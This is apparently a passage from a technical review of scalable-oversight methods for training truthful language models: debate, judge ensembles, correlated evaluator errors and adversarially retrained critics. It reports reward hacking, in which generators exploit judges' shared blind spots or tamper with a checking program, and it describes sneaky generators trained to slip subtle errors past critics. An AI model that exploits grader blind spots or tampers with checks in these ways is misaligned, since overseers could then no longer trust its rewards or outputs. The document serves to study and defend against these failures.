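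A designer cannot avoid the problem by asking for the complete argument in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short in a form an AI can check but far too long to write out in steps a person can check. Debate therefore has to follow a single path through those steps, and a player must be able to identify the faulty part to choose that path.

Elasky and colleagues argue that the theoretical problem does not apply directly to their experiments because it assumes a different debate structure. A practical version of the problem still applies. If the critic cannot state a flaw that the judge can confirm, the critique gives the judge no better reason to reject the answer.

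Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One player, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability but does not have to identify which is false. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

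Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be true, and one is false but nobody can tell which. The estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same estimates are also compatible with a conclusion that is certainly false, because the one error is equally likely to be in any of the 100 steps. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, but it knows no more about the steps than the estimator does, so a dishonest prover loses its advantage even though the error remains hidden.

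The same defence can defeat an honest prover. Even if all 100 steps are true, the estimator can give each a probability of 99%, and the prover then has to show that the correct figure is 100%. A difference of one percentage point may be too small to prove, but over the whole argument it decides the outcome. The theorem therefore assumes that true claims have stable arguments, meaning ones whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. Under this assumption, an honest player can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

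Some true claims may have no stable argument that the prover can find. A long proof is fragile in this sense if every step is essential, whereas a conclusion supported by several independent lines of evidence is not. The protocol would leave fragile claims unproven rather than accept false ones, which protects truthfulness but makes it less useful. The theorem also describes players that already use good strategies. It doesn't show whether training would lead language models to such strategies, or whether their stated probabilities would be accurate enough for the defence to work.

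## Ensembles of critics and reward models

One critic may catch an error that another misses. A developer can therefore score each answer with several critics, judges or reward models (an ensemble) and combine the scores into one reward. This helps less when the members often make the same mistakes.

Suppose three critics each miss 20% of false claims. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.2³ = 0.8% of false claims. If their misses coincide, all three miss 20%, and the developer might as well use one critic. Real critics fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 10% of false claims escape all three because the critics learned the same misconceptions, and that each critic independently misses 11% of the rest. Each critic still misses about 20% overall, and all three miss

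0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11³ = 10.1%

Nearly all of this comes from the shared blind spot.

At the start of training, this ensemble catches 90% of the generator's false claims, while a single critic would catch 80%. But false claims in the blind spot that all its critics share always earn the full reward, while other false claims rarely do, so training shifts the generator's errors towards the blind spot. Once half of the generator's false claims lie there, the ensemble catches only 50% of them, and once they all do, it catches none. The average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the ensemble will work as training continues.

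Even when the critics' misses are independent, all of them miss the same 8 false claims in every 1,000. If these claims concern unrelated facts, they should do little harm, like the scattered errors in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues.

### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this overlap as a number of independent judges. If J judges make errors of the same typical size, with an average correlation of ρ between any two of them, then averaging their scores removes as much error as averaging

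J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes the ten worth 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. A hundred such judges would be worth 4.6, and no number of them could be worth more than 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8.

Afrin and Shihab estimate that one of their four-judge panels was only as informative as about 1.5 independent judges. This estimate may be too low because they measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that such a reference judge's mistakes look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel.

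Choosing better models does not necessarily make a panel more diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between models that are individually more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of judge.

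The correlation also limits how well an ensemble withstands selection. Suppose a developer draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped and have no constant bias, the expected overstatement of that answer's quality is at most

√(2v · log K)

where v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. With 32 answers, the limit is 2.6 times a single judge's typical error. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 lower it to 1.4 times, but infinitely many would lower it only to 1.2. The result covers selection from a fixed number of answers. As Afrin and Shihab note, it does not cover training in which the generator changes and the judges' errors change with it.

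Disagreement among the judges does not reveal an error they all share. If every judge scores a biography one point too high because it sounds confident, their scores match those of unbiased judges reading a biography that is one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these two cases, so the developer needs outside evidence. Moya and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a single judge.

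### Four ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean of the scores. The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest scores are, and the minimum gives an answer the lowest score that any member assigned. A variance-penalised score subtracts an amount that grows with disagreement:

mean − λ · variance

The minimum and the variance penalty are both forms of pessimistic scoring, which treats disagreement as a reason to withhold reward.

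To see how much each rule penalizes true answers, suppose each of the three critics also rejects 10% of true claims, and all their mistakes are independent. A critic gives 1 to a claim it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. The table shows the average reward with λ = 0.5.

| Rule | False claim | True claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Median (two of three must accept) | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
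| Minimum (all three must accept) | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The minimum accepts hardly any false claims, but it rejects 27% of true ones, compared with 3% for the median. With ten critics, it would reject 65% of true claims. The mean rarely rejects a true claim outright, but it reduces the reward for true claims by 10% on average, and the variance penalty raises that loss to 13%.

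The median does best in the last column, which measures the incentive for accuracy before the generator starts exploiting the critics, but the minimum is harder to exploit. Under the mean, an error earns at least a third of the reward if any of the three critics misses it, which happens for 49% of false claims. The median rewards an error only if at least two critics miss it (10%), and the minimum only if all three do (0.8%). A pessimistic rule therefore gives the generator fewer errors to exploit but also discourages some true statements.

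If the critics always make the same mistakes, all four rules give false claims 0.20 and true claims 0.90, because combining scores cannot help when the critics never disagree.

### Preference models with different random seeds

Much of the experimental work on ensembles concerns models of human preference, not critics that look for false statements. It tests whether an ensemble predicts raters' preferences more reliably than a single model, and whether a generator can exploit the ensemble.

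Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two sources of diversity in reward model ensembles. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, again with different seeds. A "pretrain ensemble" had five members from different pretraining runs, while the members of a "finetune ensemble" shared one pretraining run.

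The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about which of many answers was best. Given 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest reward models chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they did not.

The next table gives the results of selection with the largest reward models and the mean score. A win means that a bigger reward model, trained on the same preferences, scored the selected answer higher than an answer from the starting generator.

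| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The choice of reward models in the ensemble mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. For summaries, the pretrain ensemble won 90.0% of the time with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. The two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation, did slightly better only with the smallest reward models.

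Reinforcement learning put more optimisation pressure on the reward models. Summarisers trained with the middle-sized reward models, and only a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, received average scores from the bigger reward model of 1.43 for a single model, 1.56 for a finetune ensemble and 2.04 for a pretrain ensemble. With the smallest reward models, weakening that penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single model and by less, from −0.34 to −0.82, for a pretrain ensemble.

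Eisenstein and colleagues also identified patterns that every member of the ensemble rewarded. The share of assistant replies written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. They suggest that training moved the generator's answers so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

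The experiment most closely related to truthfulness used news summaries, with rewards from models trained to judge whether one text supports another rather than from preferences. Ensembles helped only a little, and it hardly mattered whether their members had different pretraining. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, and every member of the ensemble rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models led the generator to the same easy strategy of saying less, as in the biography game. An ensemble can correct only its members' mistakes in measuring the objective, and here the objective itself left out informativeness.

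*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reached a more favourable conclusion. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers in place of human raters, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, each with a different fine-tuning seed, and used them to improve a generator with 1.4 billion parameters.

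When the researchers selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the large model's score did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. Without label noise, all three rules scored about 30% better than a single reward model, and with noise they scored up to about 75% better. In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. Adding a fourth model to the ensemble helped, but a fifth made little difference.

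Coste and colleagues probably got a better result than Eisenstein and colleagues because the two experiments differed in what counted as a mistake. Milder selection cannot explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues chose from far more answers. They used the large reward model to define quality, so any bias toward length or lists that it shared with the small ones would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and also examined the outputs for habits that the scores would not reveal. Coste and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that pessimistic scoring limits the exploitation of errors peculiar to one reward model, but it could not detect errors in the large reward model itself.

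More recent preference work has tried to get the benefit of several reward models while running only one. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train a reward model with several specialised components and then merge those components. Their merged model generally led to better results than four separate models combined by the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. The score from a larger reward model still declined after peaking.

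### Judges asked whether an answer is correct

Fewer studies have asked an ensemble a question about truth. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K mathematics problems without using the known answers. They asked a judge "Is the answer correct?" about each solution and used the log probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. In the basic version, the generator judged its own solutions, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training on known answers.

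With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. They repeated the final answer and called it "the only logical conclusion". Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges from different model families: the generator itself and frozen versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The generator had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

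A more pessimistic rule might not have prevented this, because averaging logarithms is already fairly pessimistic. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.29. The generator therefore could not keep raising its reward while one judge still gave "Yes" a very low probability. One of the four judges was also the generator itself, with all the same misconceptions, which is a weakness a developer could avoid.

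Outside information helped more than extra judges. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the single judge the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The generator could not tell which solutions the judge would check against a known answer, so a trick that worked only on an uninformed judge risked failing.

Afrin and Shihab tested ways of combining five judges' scores on GSM8K, using the scores to select solutions without any training. For each problem, the judges scored 32 solutions from a very small generator, and the selected solution was checked against the known answer. At least one solution was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct solution for 12 of them, selecting by the minimum or with a variance penalty gave 13 each, and using the best single judge gave 9. These differences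 are within the margin of error. Compared with the average single judge, using all five gained 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The generator solved only 3% of problems on a typical attempt, so the result may not hold for a stronger one.

The members of an ensemble can also share a tendency to reject true answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer the judges accepted earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and an abstention earned 0.5. The judges, which saw no reference answer, accepted so many wrong answers at their normal threshold that the models did not learn to abstain. The researchers therefore also tried stricter thresholds. At the strictest, the judges accepted 35% of the untrained model's answers.

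At that threshold, the judges rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Only 12 of the 750 training questions were about former-state capitals that the model named correctly. Even so, on questions not used in training, Llama models trained with any of four judges refused to name 89 to 98% of the former-state capitals they had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the models still gave the right capital for 95% of the questions they had refused.

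When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases, though some of that overlap would occur by chance among judges this strict. If these false rejections had been independent, a majority vote would have removed many of them, as the median does in the example above. Instead, a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the models trained with it refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals. Accuracy and the overall abstention rate did not reveal the loss.

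The judges differed more when each accepted as many answers as the answer key did, which gives an ensemble more to gain. Llama then lost about 40% of the former-state capitals with two of the judges, but only 3% and 7% with the other two. Evidence still made a bigger difference than the choice of judge model, because the models lost none of these capitals when the judge saw the reference answer.

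Yue and Vance got better results with a different kind of vote. They drew 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model, and if at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On a 100-point scale, the trained models scored within 0.2 points of those trained on the answer key, and they refused only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. The votes were final before training began, so the generator could not influence them. However, this method rewards any falsehood that the model repeats consistently. One model was so overconfident on one set of questions that it scored 3.4 points below its counterpart trained on the answer key until the researchers required more agreement.

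### Several adversaries that learn

The members of these ensembles gave scores, and none learned to search for the generator's latest errors. Training against several adversaries that do learn comes from earlier work on image generation. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan, 2016) trained one generator against two or five discriminators, each of which improved separately.

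The generator could train against the most successful discriminator, which corresponds to the minimum rule, or against the mean of them all. The most successful discriminator can be too harsh early in training. It recognises every generated image as fake, so the generator learns which images to avoid but not what to produce instead. With the mean, the generator gets useful feedback as soon as it fools one discriminator. In one version, the generator controlled the harshest discriminator's weight, lowering it at first and raising it later.

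On images of handwritten digits, this adjustable version did best in pairwise comparisons, with a score of 0.127. Training against the mean of the discriminators scored 0.007, training against the harshest one scored −0.034, and a standard network with one discriminator scored −0.122. Training with five discriminators also reached a steady state in about half as many steps as training with one. Durugkar and colleagues kept the discriminators different by varying their depth and how much of each network was randomly switched off during training.

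A discriminator of this kind checks whether an image looks real, which is closer to plausibility than to truth. Recent adversarial methods for language models mostly use a single opponent. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes two of them, GAD, which trains a discriminator to help one model imitate another, and RARO, which trains a critic alongside the generator. *RLAC* also uses a single critic. Direct evidence is therefore lacking for setups in which several trained critics try to refute a language model's claims.

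Adding a validator would change how many true claims such an ensemble rejects. Suppose an answer fails if the validator upholds any critic's objection. This is the minimum rule, which rejected 27% of true claims when the three critics in the example gave the verdicts themselves. A sound validator dismisses every objection to a true claim, so the ensemble would reject no true claims, and it would still catch 99.2% of false ones if the critics' misses were independent. With an imperfect validator, each additional critic adds another chance of rejecting a true claim.

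The problem with harsh discriminators would also recur, because *RLAC*'s algorithm learns nothing from an instruction when the critics refute every answer to it. Adding critics would help little unless their knowledge differed.

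## Critics retrained against new and earlier opponents

Besides combining several critics at once in an ensemble, a developer can change the critic over time so that tricks the generator has learned stop working. There are four easily confused ways to do this.

| Practice | Critic that supplies the reward | Answers it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous updating | One critic, always in its latest version | The generator's current answers |
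| Training on history | One critic, always in its latest version | Current answers mixed with earlier ones |
| Switching, or rotation | Different members of a pool at different times | Depends on the design; members may stay frozen |
| Replacement | A new critic, after which the old one retires | Whatever the developer chooses |

*RLAC* updates its co-trained critic continuously. Kirchner and colleagues combined replacement with history by restarting their verifier each round but keeping the earlier solutions.

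### Forgetting and cycling

Training a neural network on new examples can make it worse at tasks it learned earlier. Suppose a generator can get a false date past its critic by using vague wording or by inventing a source. The critic catches 90% of the errors that use the method it has just trained on, but only 30% of those that use the other.

If a generator words false dates vaguely, a critic trained on its current answers learns to catch them, and their average reward soon falls to, say, 0.1. A false date with an invented source would earn 0.7, so the generator starts inventing sources. The critic learns to catch those but gets worse at catching vague dates, so the generator can go back to them. Each update makes the critic better against the current answers, but after many rounds neither model has improved overall. A critic trained on both tricks might catch 75% of each. It would catch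 less of the newest trick than a critic trained only on that trick, but the generator would gain nothing by switching between the two.

In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report this kind of forgetting in a generator. Fine-tuning their model on one data set and then another could erase what it had learned from the first, so they trained it on the two sets merged.

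Oscillation also occurs in practice. In one experiment in *Right in the Right Way*, a model wrote stories while a discriminator learned to tell them from human-written ones. The discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier when the discriminator read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the full text.

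### A saboteur for single steps

In *SPC* ("self-play critic", 2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a critic of mathematical reasoning against a "sneaky generator", a model that rewrites a correct step from a solution to introduce an error. Both started as copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and one step, then writes a short critique and declares the step correct or incorrect.

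The researchers test whether a rewritten step does harm by having a model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They keep the pair only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the known answer and none from the altered step do. Because this test measures harm to the solution rather than falsehood, it could count a true remark as an error if it leads the model into a dead end, and it does not count a false remark that the model later corrects.

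The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The sneaky generator gets 1 if its step is harmful and the critic accepts it, and −1 otherwise. The critic also has to judge unaltered steps, so it cannot get the full reward by rejecting every step. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so the critic can get 1 even when the reasoning in its critique is wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of a second training round. The scores come from ProcessBench, a set of 1,700 correct and 1,700 incorrect steps labelled by people, on which guessing would score 50%.

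| Critic | Games that supplied its training data | Sneaky generator's win rate in the newest games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | None | – | 70.8% |
| After round 1 | Initial generator against initial critic | 20.6% | 76.8% |
| Round 2, first version | Round 1 data, plus improved generator against improved critic | 13.2% | 72.0% |
| Round 2, second version | Round 1 data, plus improved generator against initial critic | 32.5% | 77.7% |

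Both second-round critics trained on the old data as well as the new, so the experiment does not show that old data prevents forgetting. In the first version, the critic got worse despite the old data. The two versions pitted the sneaky generator against different critics to collect the new data. Chen and colleagues suggest that a critic learns little from a game it nearly always wins, and that the unsuccessful critic may have overfitted. The starting point may also have mattered. The successful critic was trained from the initial critic, but they do not say where the unsuccessful one started.

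With 3,400 test steps, each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. That could explain the final gain of 0.9 points, but not the drop of 4.8 points. Chen and colleagues report only one training run for each version, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

A single score also does not separate missed errors from false alarms. Results for both are available on two other benchmarks, PRM800K and DeltaBench. As before, d is the share of errors that the critic catches, and f is the share of correct steps that it rejects.

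| Critic | PRM800K: d | f | d − f | DeltaBench: d | f | d − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 74.2% | 32.2% | 42.0 | 64.0% | 54.1% | 9.9 |
| After round 1 | 86.1% | 40.6% | 45.5 | 49.3% | 31.6% | 17.7 |
| After round 2 | 76.9% | 25.2% | 51.7 | 52.8% | 31.8% | 21.0 |

On PRM800K, the critic flagged more steps as wrong after the first round of training, then fewer after the second. On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models, the final critic caught fewer errors than the initial one and scored better overall only because it rejected far fewer correct steps. The incentive for accuracy, d − f, rose on both benchmarks but remained small on DeltaBench, perhaps because the critic had trained only on short solutions.

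All of these figures describe the critic. Chen and colleagues did not use it to train a model to give correct answers, so the figures provide no evidence that a generator became more truthful.

### Keeping old opponents in the training data

*Right in the Right Way* describes a more deliberate defence against forgetting. The discriminator trains on two stores of the generator's past answers, one with the most recent answers and the other with a random sample of all answers since training began. Each training batch takes half of its generator answers from each store.

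This discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from the generator's output, not to detect falsehood. Its estimate of how likely an answer is to be a demonstration becomes part of the generator's reward. In one experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote the demonstrations. The generator had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a program checked the result. However, the generator could tamper with the program, and about 10% of the demonstrations included such tampering. The generator's reward was the program's output, 0 or 1, multiplied by the discriminator's estimate.

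An ideal discriminator that knows only whether an answer tampers with the program would estimate

D = ρ / (ρ + π)

where ρ is the share of demonstrations that handle the program in the same way, and π is the share of the generator's answers that do. If half of the generator's answers tamper, a tampered answer gets 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) = 0.17 and an honest one gets 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50) = 0.64, so tampering becomes less common. Once only 1% of answers tamper, the estimates reverse. A tampered answer now gets 0.10 / 0.11 = 0.91 and an honest one only 0.48, which invites the trick back.

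Including older answers in the batch can prevent this. Suppose 30% of the answers in the historical store involve tampering. If half of the batch comes from each store, π for tampering is 15.5%, so a tampered answer gets 0.39 and an honest one gets 0.52. Because the honest answer scores higher, training does not push the generator back toward tampering.

In the experiment, tampering rose around the 30th update and then fell back to nearly zero, while accuracy on the original task rose from 20% to 60%. When the researchers instead relied on a penalty for drifting from the starting model, over 96% of answers involved tampering. The result fits the calculation, but they published no run without the historical store, so the store's contribution is unknown. The method also left some instability, which the paper lists as a limitation.

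Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a critic on errors by current and past versions of a sneaky generator. The critic is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. These errors make up half of its training examples, and correct steps make up the other half. They chose this mixture "to prevent forgetting", but did not test the critic without the past versions.

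Wang and colleagues also combined data from successive rounds, in what they call the Critic-Discernment Game. A generator answers a mathematics problem and then receives an objection. If its answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the error, and if it is right, a misleading critic invents one. Both critics get the same instructions, which describe the answer as wrong, so that their style doesn't reveal which one wrote the objection. The generator then decides whether to revise its answer.

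In one game, the generator counted the arrangements of the letters in THAT as 4! = 24. The helpful critic pointed out the repeated T, and the generator corrected the answer to 12. In another game, the generator correctly calculated the mean of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5 as 31/90. The misleading critic called this the wrong kind of average, and the generator accepted the criticism and ended with a chain of equations in which 31/90 equalled 31/30.

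The researchers matched players from different rounds. Against a misleading critic with little training, the share of false objections that the generator resisted rose from 24.0% to 56.3%. The first-round generator did worst against the second-round misleading critic. The generator therefore did not seem to get worse at resisting earlier opponents, but two rounds are too few to reveal a cycle, and the researchers did not run a comparison without the older data.

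### Keeping the players evenly matched

*Right in the Right Way* keeps the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the generator by updating it only when its accuracy on the generator's latest answers falls below 80%. The researchers did not test this rule separately either. Pausing updates this way might be risky for a critic that judges truth, because it could still misjudge up to 20% of answers, and those could all involve the same kind of error.

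The sneaky generator's reward also affects the balance. In *SPC*, the generator has to produce a step that contains a real error and that the critic accepts, because the easiest way to get a step accepted is to leave it correct. When Chen and colleagues left failed attempts at sabotage out of the generator's training data, 12.1% of its rewritten steps caused the solver to fail, compared with 21.5% before this training.

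Juneja and colleagues distinguish between two ways their sneaky generator can fail. It gets 1 for an error that fools the critic, 0 for an error that the critic catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. Even if the critic catches every error, training therefore still favors real errors over correct steps. A program determines whether a step is wrong by comparing it with the reference solution, for example by checking whether two formulas are equivalent.

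The sabotage became subtler during training. One problem involves a die with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, which change depending on the first roll. The chance of a 2 on the second roll is 1/3 if the first is odd and 1/6 if it is even. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd numbers. Later, it calculated both chances correctly but gave them equal weight, which produced 1/4. Since an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, the right answer is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

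The critic still missed some kinds of error. For example, it accepted a solution that applied a theorem about alternating series to a series whose signs do not alternate from one term to the next. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced such errors. Keeping every past opponent would not help with an error that none of them had made. A larger sneaky generator improved the results more than a larger critic did.

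They also changed the update rule to reduce cycling. Let z be the parameters of both players and F(z) the combined gradient of their losses. An ordinary update moves z against F(z). Theirs is

z_{t+1} = z_t − η(2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}))

where η is the size of the step. The expression in brackets equals the current gradient plus its change since the previous update, so each player partly anticipates the other's next move. A separate term rewards both players for keeping their outputs varied.

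When the critic guided another model's solutions, that model's accuracy was 85.2% with both the new update rule and the reward for variety, 79.2% without the update rule, 80.9% without the reward, and 78.4% without either. Both measures therefore seem to improve accuracy, although the paper gives no error margins. Juneja and colleagues also prove that such updates converge to an equilibrium, but the proof assumes a well-behaved game, and they do not claim that their networks reach one.

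The critic's scoring rule can also make the game collapse. Suppose the critic gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared difference between that score and the correct label. If it always gives 0.5, it loses 0.25 per answer. If it gives only 0 or 1 and is right 70% of the time, it loses an average of 0.30, so a critic with that accuracy does better by always giving 0.5. If one model is both generator and critic and is rewarded for correct verdicts, it could also learn to write empty answers, which are easy to recognise as wrong. The developer would then see high critic accuracy even though the generator had become useless.

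Two critics with opposite aims may protect against another imbalance. Wang and colleagues measured how much the generator's accuracy changed when they asked it to recheck its own answers.

| Critics during training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Both | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Misleading only | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Helpful only | −1.2 | −0.5 |

On the harder MATH problems, training with one kind of critic made rechecking worse than in the original model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generator learned either to trust every objection or to ignore them all. On GSM8K, though, even one kind of critic gave a slightly better result than none.

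### Effects on the generator's answers

Juneja and colleagues come closest to showing that an adversarially trained critic can improve another model's answers. They trained Gemma-3-12B on mathematics with several rewards and measured its accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Known final answers | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Earlier process reward model | 83.0% | 51.6% |
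| Adversarially trained critic | 86.8% | 58.6% |

The critic's advantage over known final answers is surprising, but scoring each step gives the model more detailed guidance than checking only the final answer. The critic had learned from a different generator, and the paper does not describe retraining it against Gemma. The experiment is evidence that adversarial training can produce a useful critic, but it does not test whether retraining the critic would stop Gemma from exploiting it.

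Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over the earlier process reward model when the critics only guided solutions and the solver was not trained. That figure is hard to reconstruct. For one solver, they report an average difference of 12.6 points, but the difference on any single benchmark is at most 6.4. If all five benchmarks count equally, the average gain across the four solvers is about 2.3 points.

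The Critic-Discernment Game modestly improved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 49.4% to 51.7% on MATH500 and from 85.3% to 86.8% on GSM8K. Training on the model's own correct solutions, without a critic, gave 50.8% and 87.2%. The game helped more with detecting faulty steps, raising detection accuracy on MATH problems from 55.4% to 67.5%. A second round did not always help. It lowered a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 from 57.6% to 56.1%.

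Chen and colleagues used their critic while another model was solving problems. If the critic rejected a step, the model tried again, up to five times. This raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 from 78.0% to 83.0%. The model's own parameters did not change, so the benefit depends on having the critic present.

### Switching between critics

No published experiment appears to switch between several truthfulness critics on a schedule during training and compare the result with training against one continuously updated critic. Durugkar and colleagues came closest by adjusting the weighting of several discriminators, but these judged images, and all of them kept learning. *SPC* reused an earlier critic in its second round, but only to collect training data.

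Switching between critics very quickly may differ little from using an ensemble. Suppose a developer picks one of three critics at random for each update, and only one of them misses a certain error. An answer with that error then gets the full reward a third of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1/3. Averaging the three critics' scores also gives it 1/3. With the simple update rule, both designs therefore move the generator in the same direction on average, although switching adds noise and runs only one critic per update instead of three.

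Longer turns give the generator time to adapt to one critic before the next takes over. It is an open question whether rotating critics this way removes the generator's tricks or only teaches it a new set for each critic. An experiment could give the same amount of computation to a continuously updated critic, a critic trained on history, and a rotating pool, then compare the generators' accuracy using known answers that were not used in training. It would also need to test the final critics on errors from every earlier stage, because a critic can do well against the latest generator but no longer catch the first one's errors.
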